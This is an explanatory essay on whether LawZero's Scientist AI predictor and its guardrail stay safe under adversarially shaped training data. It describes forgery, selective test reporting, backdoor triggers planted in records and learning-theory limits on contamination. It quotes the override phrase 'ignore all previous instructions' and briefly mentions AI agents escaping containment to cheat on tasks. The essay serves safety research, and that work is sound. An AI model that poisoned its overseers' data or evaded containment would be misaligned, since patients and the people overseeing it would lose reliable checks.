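# Can a pure predictor stay safe when its training data has been shaped by an adversary?

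## What a pure predictor is and how its data can be shaped

A pure predictor is an AI system that only outputs probabilities for statements and is not trained to bring anything about. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a predictor given the sentence "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" might return 0.05. LawZero is a Montreal non-profit founded in 2025 by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and its design, Scientist AI, is the leading current proposal for such a system. Supporters expect a very capable predictor to be safer than an equally capable agent, which is a system that chooses actions to reach goals. But a predictor still has to learn from data, and much of the available data comes from parties with a stake in its answers.

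### A guardrail in a hospital

LawZero plans to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail, with working products due in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). A guardrail withholds an output or blocks an action when the predictor's estimate of the added harm is too high. Suppose an AI agent that maintains a hospital's software proposes to install an update on the pumps that feed drugs into patients' veins. Before installation, a predictor estimates the probability that the statement "installing this update will injure a patient within a month" is true. A rule then compares that probability with a threshold, here 1%. The rule allows the update if the estimate is 0.4%, but if it is 3%, the rule blocks the update and a technician reviews it.

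*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general scheme. Because words like "harm" are vague, the predictor estimates the chance that an action violates at least one plausible reading of the safety rule, so an action that exploits a loophole in one reading can still be blocked. The guardrail can also screen the predictor's own answers. In a toy case from LawZero, a user asks whether a certain procedure will yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it will, then a 30% chance that releasing this figure leads to harm, and the surrounding software withholds the answer. The risk of releasing an answer is compared with the risk of releasing nothing, just as the hospital has to compare the risk of updating the pumps with the risk of keeping the old version.

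The rule contains no information about pumps. An adversary who wants a faulty update installed can therefore try to influence the number without tampering with the hospital's systems, for example by altering the predictor's training data.

### Why a predictor might be safer than an agent

Developers of leading models first train them to imitate human text and then apply reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes rewarded behavior more likely. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio hypothesizes that this training led to much recent misbehavior, including incidents in 2026 in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks. On this account, models pick up patterns of goal-seeking by imitating text written by people with goals, and reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever gets results. That can include staying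 in operation and gaining control, which help with almost any goal.

According to Bengio and colleagues (2025), loss of control requires a system to combine intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to it) and goal-directedness. A pure predictor keeps the intelligence, but its only action is to output a probability. Its training compares that probability with fixed records, never with what happened after somebody read it. If developers reward the hospital agent for finishing maintenance jobs, its training favors whatever gets the pump update installed, whereas nothing in the predictor's training depends on whether the hospital installs the update.

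This argument is about incentives, and its proponents admit some gaps. Users act on a predictor's answers, so the answers change the world even if the system can do nothing else. Training that rewarded long-run accuracy could therefore favor answers that make the world easier to predict. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. Scientist AI's designers try to prevent this by requiring consequence-invariance, which means that training never favors a predictor because of what its answers would cause. But no training method can stop a user from turning a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next to reach some goal, and then doing it.

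### From oracles to Scientist AI

The idea is older than today's language models. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "Oracle AI" for a superintelligent system that can only answer questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control such a system, including physical isolation and limits on which questions to ask, and found considerable difficulties even with a system this narrow.

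*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to language models. It proposed treating such a model as a predictor of what a "camera" will show, where the camera is the whole procedure that collects, filters and stores the training text. The comparison comes from a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault. Someone who sees only the predicted camera footage cannot tell whether the diamond is safe or a thief has put a screen in front of the lens and stolen it.

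Scientist AI grew out of work on guardrails. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proposed rejecting any action whose probability of harm is too high, and the 2025 paper turned this into a research plan. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) then gave a formal safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They want to train a system that is very unlikely to develop preferences at all, whereas earlier oracle research looked for ways to contain a superintelligence that had already been built.

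### Prior, posterior, loss and calibration

A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner assigns before looking at the data. Suppose one pump update in ten has a dangerous fault, faulty updates always injure someone, and sound ones never do. The prior probability of harm is then 10%. Nobody has such a base rate for hypotheses about the world at large, so Bengio and colleagues propose favoring short hypotheses by halving the prior for each extra bit of description, which means ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

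The posterior is what results from updating the prior on data by Bayes' rule. Suppose that a sound update passes every test run while a faulty one passes half of them. One clean test report brings the probability of a fault down to

(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 5.3%.

The probability of a fault is 1.4% after three clean reports and 0.7% after four, which is below the hospital's threshold. Updating can only reweight hypotheses that the prior already includes. If the prior had given faults a probability of zero, no number of failed tests would raise it. For the same reason, the bounds on harm in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* hold only if the prior gives the true theory some weight.

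Nobody can carry out this calculation for every hypothesis about the world, so developers train a neural network to approximate it. Training lowers a number called the training loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit the records. A common choice is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the recorded result. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90%, and 2.30 if it was 10%. It depends on the record, not on the event behind it. If someone forges a record of a safe installation and developers train on it as if it were accurate, the loss is higher for networks that gave a lower probability to the installation being safe.

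Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means it rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe, provided the report does not affect the outcome. Another proper scoring rule is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0. A forecaster who thinks harm is 30% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 30%, and 0.25 for reporting either 10% or 50%, so reporting 30% is best. Absolute difference is not a proper scoring rule, because the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% and only 0.30 for reporting zero. A guardrail predictor trained that way would report a 30% risk of injury as zero, and the guardrail would let the action through. The condition that the report does not affect the outcome also matters here, because the pump forecast determines whether the installation takes place.

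A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Out of 100 updates to which a calibrated predictor gives a 30% chance of harm, about 30 cause harm. Calibration alone is a weak requirement, because a predictor that gave every update the base rate of 10% would be perfectly calibrated, and the hospital's rule would then block every update. Calibration also depends on what is being predicted. Bengio and colleagues point out that unbiased, well-calibrated inference does not by itself prevent deception or bias, since a system can predict well what people will write without giving the probability that it is true.

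### Four ways to shape the data

The simplest method is forgery. If a vendor with a faulty update writes four clean reports of tests that nobody ran, a predictor that takes reports at face value lowers its probability that the update is faulty from 10% to 0.7%. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) discuss the same attack on a larger scale, an internet flooded with text stating that the Earth is flat. They answer it with contextualization, rewriting the training text to distinguish "source S said X" from "X is true". Each flat-Earth page then becomes evidence about the people who write such pages. This helps a good deal against anonymous repetition, but less when the forger also fakes the source. Hubinger and colleagues note that a date or web address attached to a text is also an observation that somebody may have faked or mislabelled.

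An adversary can also mislead a predictor with only true records by choosing which ones to include. A faulty update passes half its test runs, so the vendor repeats the test until four runs come out clean, which takes eight runs on average, and submits only those four. Every report is true and carries the right source, yet a predictor that treats them as an ordinary sample still puts the chance that the update is faulty at 0.7%. A predictor that knew the vendor's procedure would stay at 10%, because the procedure eventually yields four clean runs whether or not the update is faulty. To guard against this, a predictor needs to know how the records were chosen, which the records themselves may not show.

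An adversary can instead plant a trigger by adding records in which some rare feature, perhaps an odd phrase in the release notes, always appears with harmless updates. If the network learns this connection, it has a backdoor, which is behavior learned from poisoned records that appears only when the input contains the trigger. Its estimates for all other updates can remain good. The hospital may test the predictor on thousands of past installations and find nothing wrong, because none of them contains the phrase. The vendor then puts the phrase into the harmful update it wants the hospital to install.

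Finally, an adversary can react to what the predictor publishes. A vendor whose update got 3% can submit different evidence, see which kind changes the figure, and supply more of it before the next round of training. Forecasts can also change the data without an adversary. When the rule blocks an update, nobody learns whether it would have injured a patient, so later datasets contain outcomes only for the updates that the predictor let through. Researchers use the term performative prediction for cases where announcing a forecast changes the outcome. Keeping the dataset fixed during training, as the Scientist AI design requires, stops the feedback within one training run. But Bengio and colleagues allow the observed consequences of a deployed predictor into the larger dataset for the next run, so a patient adversary can still influence that dataset.

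Another AI system may have written the shaped data. Hubinger and colleagues treat this as the most serious danger for predictors built on language models, because a predictor that infers that a malign AI probably wrote a text will reproduce that AI's output, and its users may not notice. They add that the predictor is more likely to make this inference when asked for something extraordinary, because a non-human author better explains a document that no human could plausibly have written. The problem is more direct when the predictor is used as a guardrail. The agent that proposes the pump update may also write the installation logs and test summaries on which the hospital later trains the predictor, which would then assess the agent partly on evidence the agent supplied.

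### Three meanings of "safe"

People who call a pure predictor safe may mean that it has no goals of its own, that it is accurate about the world, or that it causes no harm when somebody uses it. A predictor can easily have one of these properties without the others. The predictor whose estimate was moved to 0.7% by four forged reports has no goals and has made no error in its arithmetic, but it is wrong about the pumps, and patients get hurt. In the toxin example, the danger comes from an answer that may be accurate. LawZero acknowledges that its training, which is meant to produce neither a sycophant nor a schemer, does not make the result a saint.

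The formal case for Scientist AI is mainly about goals. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest when its answers follow from its prior, its class of models and its data, regardless of the effects those answers will have. They accept that an honest predictor can be mistaken. Their safety argument excludes harm from honest mistakes and from misuse, and they measure safety against the posterior instead of the unknown truth. They also assume that nobody has selected the data to steer the posterior toward harm, which they believe would be difficult.

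A prediction can therefore accurately reflect its data and still be wrong about the world, and an adversary who controls some of the data will try to cause this. We need to establish how much accuracy and harmlessness a pure predictor loses under each kind of data shaping, and whether shaped data can also invalidate the argument that the predictor has no goals.

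## The Scientist AI safety case and what it assumes about the data

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives the formal argument for Scientist AI, which compares a trained predictor with an ideal target. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that departs from this target in a dangerous way. They assume that the target itself is safe. Since the target depends on the training data, an adversary who shapes the data can try to make the target unsafe, which the proof does not rule out.

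### From raw text to a probability

Contextualization sorts training records into two kinds. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a certain place and time. In the hospital, a reading from a flow meter could enter the dataset as a factual observation. The vendor's sentence "the update passed its tests" would enter as "the vendor stated on 3 May that the update passed its tests". Every record is then true, even if the vendor lied, so it makes sense to update on it by Bayes' rule. The paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no algorithm for it.

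The training target is the posterior, which the paper writes as

P_n( · ) = P_0( · | D_n),

where P_0 is the prior and D_n is the dataset of n records. The prior ranges over causal models, which are programs that specify how each fact about the world depends on other facts. Developers train the predictor, Q, to minimize a loss that is zero only if Q gives every query the same probability as P_n does. More computing power brings Q closer to P_n. It does not bring P_n closer to the true probabilities, which the paper writes as P*. Only better data or a better prior can do that.

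Outside mathematics and the sciences, almost all records are communication acts, so a predictor could become very good at forecasting what people say while learning little about what is true. The design therefore requires that whenever a record shows a source asserting X, the statement "X is true" must be among the latent variables (the unobserved facts) that the system uses to explain the record. Training then forces Q to assign a probability to X itself. Bengio and colleagues expect such facts to help explain the records because they compress the data. A single fact, such as an overheating pump motor, can explain complaints from nurses, repair invoices and a recall notice, which would otherwise each need a separate explanation. They present this expectation as an assumption to test in any working system.

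A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes which latent statements to consider. Q assigns probabilities to them and the system averages over the possibilities. Suppose the question is whether the pump update will injure a patient, and the Explainer proposes the statement "the vendor's tests took place as reported". If Q gives this statement 80%, and puts the chance of injury at 0.5% if it is true and 6% if it is false, the averaged estimate is

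0.80 × 0.5% + 0.20 × 6% = 1.6%,

and the hospital's 1% threshold blocks the update. If further records raised the 80% to 95%, the estimate would fall to about 0.8% and the update would go ahead.

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer can propose misleading explanations without doing much damage, because only the component that estimates probabilities has to be neutral. They compare the arrangement to proof systems in which a limited but reliable verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover. The comparison is imperfect because a proof verifier checks each step against fixed rules of logic, whereas Q checks an explanation against probabilities it learned from the data.

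Keeping facts and claims in different forms also lets users ask either for the probability that the update is safe or for the probability that an engineer would call it safe. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) presents this as a partial answer to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get a model to report what it internally represents as true instead of what a person would say. He says the system might still fail to report things it has worked out, but that its confident answers can be trusted with enough data and computation. Those answers can be trusted only as far as the records the system used to work them out.

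### Training without a stake in the outcome

Consequence-invariance covers the loss, the rule for updating the network, and the choice between saved versions. For example, it rules out keeping whichever version made the best forecasts after deployment, because that version may have done well by influencing events. Developers may still train the predictor to forecast the effects its own answers would have.

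The paper also defines consequence-invariance formally, using reshufflings of possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same under any such reshuffling of the futures in the question. A training process is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its reshuffled counterpart alike.

One of the paper's examples is a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. If the predictor announces a probability between 25% and 75% for a step right, that becomes the actual probability, so any forecast in that range is correct once announced. A predictor with a hidden goal could bring the marker to +10 by forecasting that a step right is likely whenever the marker is below +10 and that a step left is likely whenever it is above, and no accuracy check would detect this. Consequence-invariance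 rules this out. Swapping left and right gives an equally probable set of futures, so any pull toward +10 on one side of zero must be matched by an equal pull toward −10 on the other. According to the paper, the requirement does not rule out steering toward zero, because zero stays in place when left and right are swapped.

All these reshufflings hold the past fixed, including the dataset, so consequence-invariance does not constrain how the records got into it. If a vendor picks test reports to produce a particular forecast, a preference about outcomes has shaped the predictor. But this happened before training began, so the training process can still fully satisfy the requirement. The posterior also satisfies it, as the paper proves for any fixed dataset.

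### The guardrail

The hospital's rule compares a probability of harm with 1%, but the paper's rule uses log-odds. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. For each answer, the guardrail takes the predicted log-odds of harm if the system releases the answer and subtracts the predicted log-odds of harm if the system withholds it. If the difference reaches a threshold, α, the system returns "noprediction".

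With α at 0.7, the guardrail withholds any answer that at least roughly doubles the odds of harm. An answer that raises the risk from 1% to 3% increases the log-odds by 1.12, so the guardrail withholds it. An answer that raises the risk from 20% to 30% increases the log-odds by only 0.54, so the guardrail allows it, even though it adds ten percentage points of risk. Designers would have to consider the background risk when choosing α. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safer choice. If the old pump software has a dangerous flaw, blocking the update is not obviously safe, and the authors say that such cases need a separate analysis.

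Small risks can also add up. If twenty answers each raise the log-odds of the same harm by 0.1, and the effects accumulate, the odds rise more than sevenfold without any single answer reaching α. The paper therefore sets a second threshold, A_safe, for the extra risk that the whole deployment may add.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Let H be a harmful event that the designers specify, such as lasting psychological damage to many users. The paper calls a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail, rather than withholding every answer, raises the log-odds of H by more than A_safe. The paper calculates both log-odds using the posterior, P_n.

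The argument then sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their loss, so that the predictors in one band are about equally far from the posterior. Two quantities describe how common dangerous ones are:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the network starts out with random weights.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a band.

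Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any band at the start, and training multiplies this fraction by at most 100, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 10,000. In general, the initial fraction in each band is at most R_shell and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so the fraction after training is at most C_bad × R_shell. Averaging over the bands gives the same bound on the overall chance. The difficult part is showing that R_shell and C_bad are small.

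For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to many initially healthy users. To let this happen, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical turns for each of 100 users, always in the dangerous direction. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio's 2025 talk has a similar calculation for Go. If about one move in a hundred is good enough and a win takes about a hundred such moves, random play wins with probability 10^−200.

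The authors call the 1% illustrative and say that the theorem does not assume independence, since R_shell is the actual fraction of predictors that make the whole pattern of errors. Suppose that one predictor in a thousand has a blind spot for emotional dependence that builds up slowly, and that this blind spot produces all 10,000 errors. R_shell is then at least one in a thousand, however many conversations the harm requires. The authors allow for a similar problem in the appendix, where their more detailed estimate of rarity can break down if the harmful errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes.

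Generating random networks and counting the dangerous ones also can't measure R_shell, because the bands that matter most contain low-loss predictors, and random networks almost never have low loss. Adversarial testing could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but the authors accept that testing alone cannot confirm the claim.

For C_bad, they rely on consequence-invariance. Training receives no signal about which predictors would cause H, so it could favor dangerous ones only if dangerousness correlated with something training does respond to, such as the loss gradients. The authors consider a strong correlation unlikely to arise by accident. But an adversary who writes some of the records may be able to create one deliberately.

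### Where the argument needs trustworthy data

Several premises depend on who supplied the records and why.

| Premise | What it requires | How an adversary could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral target | The prior and the dataset serve only to describe the world | Design either one to produce a chosen forecast |
| No hostile selection | Nobody picks records for their effect after deployment | Submit only the clean test runs |
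| Informative data | As records accumulate, they reveal all that observation could reveal about how the world works | Keep a whole class of records out, such as failed tests |
| Sound contextualization | Factual observations are true, and communication acts name the right source | Pass off a forged measurement as a factual observation |
| Stable meanings | Enough varied records fix what "X is true" means | Plant text that gives "safe" a skewed meaning |
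| Small C_bad | Training signals correlate with danger only weakly | Plant records that tie a trigger to low harm estimates |
| Guardrail adequacy | Under the posterior, the guarded system adds no more risk than A_safe | Lower the posterior's estimate of the harm |

Bengio and colleagues list the neutral target as ingredient (d) of their safety case, alongside the bound itself, the rarity of dangerous predictors and consequence-invariance. The proof of the theorem doesn't use neutrality, so the inequality holds for poisoned and clean datasets alike, provided that C_bad exists. Inferring real-world safety from the inequality does require neutrality, because without it "dangerous" no longer means what a hospital would want it to mean.

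The informative-data requirement does not rule out selected data in a finite dataset, because it only constrains the limit. As the number of records grows without end, the information the dataset carries about the correct causal model must approach all the information that observation could ever provide. A dataset can be on course to meet this requirement and still contain only the vendor's clean reports when the hospital's predictor is trained. The authors seem aware of this gap. In a remark directly after the requirement, they add that nobody should have constructed the data adversarially to cause a particular effect through deployment, and they place attacks by data selection outside the scope of their analysis.

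Their formalism does allow for suspicion about how the records were selected. It has a variable for which statement became each record, and the posterior is conditioned on these variables as well as on the records' content. An ideal reasoner could therefore consider the hypothesis that this vendor reports only its successes. The weight it gives that hypothesis depends on the prior and on what other records show about the vendor.

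Contextualization leaves no such room for doubt about factual observations. The posterior conditions on their truth, so a forged flow-meter reading that enters in factual form gets a probability of 1, and no later testimony can lower it. An adversary would gain more by corrupting the step that sorts records into facts and claims than by adding another thousand claims. The danger is greatest for experimental data. In an April 2026 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that scientific observations may need a separate syntax, because the measurement might be noisy or the experimenter might have cheated. That would help, but much of the supposedly hard evidence would then be treated as claims.

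When an audience member at his 2025 talk asked which part of the program might be hard, Bengio said that the meaning of the latent variables could drift, and suggested tests to detect this. Paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements should keep each meaning stable, according to the paper, but this requires a large and varied dataset.

### A perfect match to a bad target

Guardrail adequacy has a further problem, because the posterior is both the training target and the paper's standard for judging danger. Suppose the vendor's four forged reports carry the name of a testing laboratory the hospital trusts, and the posterior probability that the update injures somebody falls from 10% to 0.7%. Suppose also that the risk with the old software is 0.5% and that A_safe is 1, which allows the odds of harm to rise by a factor of about 2.7. Under the posterior, the update multiplies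 the odds of injury by 1.4, an increase of 0.34 in log-odds, which is within the limit. Somebody who knew about the forgery would use the 10% figure and calculate a factor of 22, an increase of 3.1, which is over the limit.

A predictor that matches the posterior exactly has zero loss. It lets the update through, but it does not count as dangerous, because the definition of danger uses the same posterior that the forgery shifted. R_shell and C_bad do not protect against this, because they limit how often training produces a predictor that departs from the target, and here the harm comes from matching it. More training can make matters worse. A predictor that by luck still put the risk at 10% would have a positive loss on this question, and training would push its estimate down toward 0.7%.

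The adversary also doesn't need to cause many separate errors. If planted records make a certain style of conversation appear harmless to users, all 10,000 misjudgments in the chatbot example follow from that single error in the target. They would be extremely unlikely only if each required its own error.

The paper acknowledges that its theorems do not settle whether P_n recognizes the relevant hazards. It also mentions that someone might engineer the prior or the data collection so that the posterior steers deployment toward harm. An appendix gives a simpler argument for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computation, Q approaches P_n, so the deployed system becomes as safe as P_n. This argument depends even more plainly on the guardrail being adequate.

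Public descriptions of the result are less clear on this point. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, explains that the argument rests on assumptions and does not cover misuse, honest mistakes, or larger agentic systems built on the predictor. It does not mention hostile data selection. It also states that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. This is true within the formal framework, where both mean staying close to the posterior, but if an adversary has moved the posterior, both can fail together.

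None of this gives the predictor a goal. In the number-line example, it would still have no preference for moving the marker to +10. But a predictor with no preferences can still serve a vendor's goal of getting the update installed.

### What the authors answer

Bengio and colleagues believe that steering the posterior by selecting data would be difficult, especially with contextualization in place, and very unlikely to happen by accident. The second claim is easier to accept, because there is no reason to expect ordinary errors in the data, or random errors in the network, to consistently favor one harmful plan. How difficult deliberate steering would be depends on the adversary's goal. To steer a general predictor toward a distant and complicated outcome, an adversary would have to anticipate how millions of records interact in a posterior that nobody can compute. But the pump vendor only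 needs to lower one number from 10% to below 1%, on a topic that few other sources cover. Bengio and colleagues don't estimate how hard either task would be.

They also argue that contextualization partly protects against poisoning, because the predictor weighs the claim inside a poisoned record against other explanations. They concede that an attacker could still skew the training data as a whole or corrupt the contextualizer.

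An audience member at Bengio's 2025 talk had put the objection more sharply, suggesting that an adversary who knows developers are rewriting the training data to mark what is true can easily manipulate that process to create backdoors or poison the system. Bengio replied that only data known to be true would get the factual syntax, and that developers have to secure data collection, for instance by making sure that text attributed to a web page really comes from that page. He also attributed many of today's poisoning problems to models treating data as instructions, and his design keeps the two separate. LawZero says, for example, that the system would treat an input containing "ignore all previous instructions" only as a record that someone wrote those words.

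These measures would stop some attacks. If a page tells the predictor to approve an update, the predictor does not follow the instruction, and if a forger imitates a laboratory's website, checking the source may expose the forgery. But knowing where a text came from does not show that it is true, or that its author reported any failed tests. A vendor who publishes selected results on its own website and under its own name passes every check that Bengio describes.

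The remaining reply is that the predictor should give a less confident answer when the data are poor or the meaning of a statement is unclear, and the guardrail should then withhold or block. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system will also estimate how far to trust its own answers, so that it can reject questions on which it is unreliable. This works well against clumsy poisoning that leaves records that openly contradict each other, but successful poisoning makes the posterior more confident, not less.

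The paper's formal definition of caution shows why. In one setting, the predictor fails if it gives an event a probability below 1% when the posterior probability is above 2%. With enough training, such failures become rare. But if forged reports have already lowered the posterior to 0.7%, a predictor that answers 0.7% does not fail by this definition, and an estimate of its approximation error will correctly be near zero.

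The Scientist AI safety case includes a further argument for data that contain traces of a malicious actor. A posterior that attributes the records to such an actor would also give a high probability to the harm the actor intends, so the guardrail would become stricter. That explanation should also appear among the Explainer's proposals, where auditors could find it. This is a strength of modelling why people say things, but it helps only if the records contain enough evidence to expose the actor, and a competent adversary will try to remove that evidence.

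Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, asked whether errors in the database of verified facts would matter if they were not massively and systematically biased. Bengio was fairly sure that a small percentage of errors would make little difference. He explained that the verified facts mainly teach the system how to express a property of the world, so that users can then ask about politics or psychology in the same form. His answer addresses occasional mistakes, but not the systematic bias that Wiblin's question excluded and that an adversary would introduce deliberately.

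Elsewhere in the interview, Bengio said of a guardrail facing an agent trained to defeat it, "The scenario of a completely adversarial case is hopeless". Neural networks always make some mistakes, and a capable opponent will find them. His solution is for one developer to train both the agent and the guardrail, so that the agent never learns to exploit the guardrail's errors. This solution doesn't work for the training data, because the developer doesn't control the people who write web pages and test reports.

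### Can anybody build it in time?

Critics also doubt that the design will ever matter in practice. According to Wiblin, they worry that the approach would be less technically solid once built, and that Scientist AI could arrive too late because leading AI systems are advancing so fast and cost so much to match.

Using Scientist AI as a monitor would also be expensive, because a company would have to train a second model of similar ability, roughly doubling its computing bill. Bengio accepted this estimate in the interview, though he thought a guardrail might need less computing power because it specializes in predicting harm. That seems at odds with his criticism that a smarter agent can find loopholes in the small monitors companies use today. He estimated that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy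 by April 2026 and expected to reach hundreds of millions with help from governments.

Bengio answered that the design changes only the training objective and how the data are presented. It can use the same networks, raw text and training methods as current models, and might reason better because it has to state explanations that fit together. Wiblin was skeptical, arguing that companies would already be investing in the approach if it produced more capable systems. Bengio replied that the mathematics was not yet public, and that competition leaves the companies little attention for anything but small changes to their current methods. The paper, published some months later, argues that a good Scientist AI predictor would retain the abilities of a standard language model, but does not test this.

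LawZero plans to gather evidence by training small models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, from scratch on contextualized data and by fine-tuning larger existing models with the new objective. Bengio said that fine-tuning forfeits the mathematical guarantees, although he expects the result to be "probably fine". The argument that R_shell is small assumes a network that starts out random, whereas an existing language model has already learned from web text in which nobody separated claims from facts. Whatever an adversary planted in that text is in the network before the contextualized training begins. Fine-tuning may weaken it, but the theorem does not show that it will. The earliest guardrails will probably be fine-tuned models, since Bengio expects the first versions not to meet all of the theorem's conditions.

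Another old objection to oracles is that a system that cannot act will understand the world less well because it cannot run experiments. Some critics go further and argue that such a system cannot learn what causes what from passive data without extra assumptions, because a correlation may have several causal explanations. Bengio answers that making the best use of existing data is a different task from choosing what data to collect next. Software around the predictor could use its probabilities to choose informative experiments, with the guardrail screening out harmful ones. The training data can also include records of what happened when other agents acted.

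This is a reasonable reply to the objection about capability, but it makes the predictor more dependent on other people's records. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, when two theories fit the past equally well, a Scientist AI averages over them and does not seek a new experiment to decide between them. If the vendor withholds the one test that would have exposed the fault, the predictor will not look for that test on its own.

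Critics have also questioned whether agents and predictors can be separated so sharply, and whether the safeguards would work on superhuman systems. Bengio conceded to 80,000 Hours that he had overemphasized the absence of agency in earlier presentations. In the longer term, LawZero plans to build an agent from the same predictor by asking which actions would achieve a user's goal without causing harm. Bengio believes that similar mathematics will apply to this agent. Any error in the posterior would affect both the agent's estimate of what works and its estimate of what is safe.

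Bengio's more recent work gives the predictor a smaller role. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) make it one layer alongside independent verification, monitoring, limits on what an agent can access, and human review. In their example, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or open a new weakness. Other checks supplement this estimate, but how much they add when the data are poisoned depends on whether they rely on the same records. If the hospital runs the update on a spare pump for a week, it gets evidence that the vendor's reports cannot influence, whereas a second AI model trained on those reports would probably repeat the predictor's mistake.

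## What learning theory proves about corrupted data

Since the 1980s, learning theorists have studied how badly an adversary who controls part of the training data can mislead a learner. Some of the limits they found apply to every learning method, however much computing power it uses, because the proofs depend only on the information in the data. Most results concern yes-or-no questions, such as whether an update will injure a patient. They bound the error in terms of the contamination rate η (eta), the fraction of the training data that the adversary controls.

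### What the adversary can do

The simplest model is Huber contamination, in which each record comes from an honest source with probability 1 − η and otherwise from a source that the adversary set up beforehand. A vendor's website that keeps publishing clean test reports would fit this model.

In 1985 Leslie Valiant introduced a stronger model called malicious noise. Chance still decides which records the adversary gets to write, but the adversary can read all the earlier records first. In *PAC learning with nasty noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) let the adversary see the whole honest dataset before choosing which records to replace. According to *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022), malicious noise roughly describes someone who can add records, while nasty noise describes someone who can also remove them. A vendor could remove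 records by persuading other hospitals to withdraw their injury reports.

In targeted poisoning, the adversary also knows which question the user will ask. This assumption is realistic for the pump vendor, who knows which update the hospital is about to consider.

Random errors do much less damage. If 20% of the recorded outcomes are flipped at random, a perfectly accurate rule disagrees with 20% of the records, while a rule that is wrong in one case out of ten disagrees with 26%. The accurate rule still fits the records better, so a learner with enough data can find it. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, shows that this works for any rate of random flips below 50%. The result supports Bengio's view that occasional errors among the verified facts matter little. According to Diochnos, learning takes no more data if an adversary decides what outcome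 to put on each randomly chosen record. The damage becomes serious when the adversary can also choose what the record is about.

### Two worlds with the same records

Diochnos gives a short proof, originally by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, that beyond a certain contamination rate no learner can reach a given accuracy. The proof describes two different worlds that produce the same data.

Suppose that 10% of the pumps in use are an old model, and that the update is safe on all the others. In World A it is also safe on the old model, so it never harms anyone. In World B it injures a patient every time somebody installs it on the old model, which means in 10% of all installations. In both worlds the adversary writes one record in eleven, and always writes a false report about the old model. Out of 1,100 records, the average numbers are:

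| Records | World A: no harm | World B: 10% harm |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, other pumps | 900 safe | 900 safe |
| Honest, old model | 100 safe | 100 injuries |
| Forged, old model | 100 injuries | 100 safe |
| What the learner sees about the old model | 100 safe, 100 injuries | 100 safe, 100 injuries |

In either world, the next record has a 9/11 chance of being a safe report about another pump, and a 1/11 chance each of being a safe report or an injury report about the old model. A million more records would only allow a more precise estimate of these proportions. Any learning method will therefore behave the same way in both worlds, and if it has to answer yes or no about the old model, it will be wrong in one of them.

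The same argument works for hazards of any size. If the hazard affects a fraction ε of installations, honest reports about it make up (1 − η)ε of the data and forged ones make up η. The two worlds look the same when these are equal, which gives

η = ε / (1 + ε).

To hide a hazard found in 10% of installations, the adversary needs 9.1% of the records. A hazard in 1% of installations takes 0.99%, and a hazard in one installation in a thousand takes about 0.1%. Rarer hazards therefore take fewer records to hide. The adversary in this proof follows a fixed recipe without looking at any other records, so even Huber contamination is enough.

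The hazard is hidden even though the injury reports in World B are still in the dataset, because nobody can tell them apart from a competitor's smear campaign. A predictor could honestly report a 50% risk for the old model, and the hospital's 1% rule would then block the update. That would protect patients in World B but let a competitor block a safe product in World A. A predictor whose prior gives smear campaigns a low probability would lean toward World B, but because of that prior and not the records.

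The proof also assumes that forged records look exactly like honest ones, including their sources, so contextualization can't break the tie.

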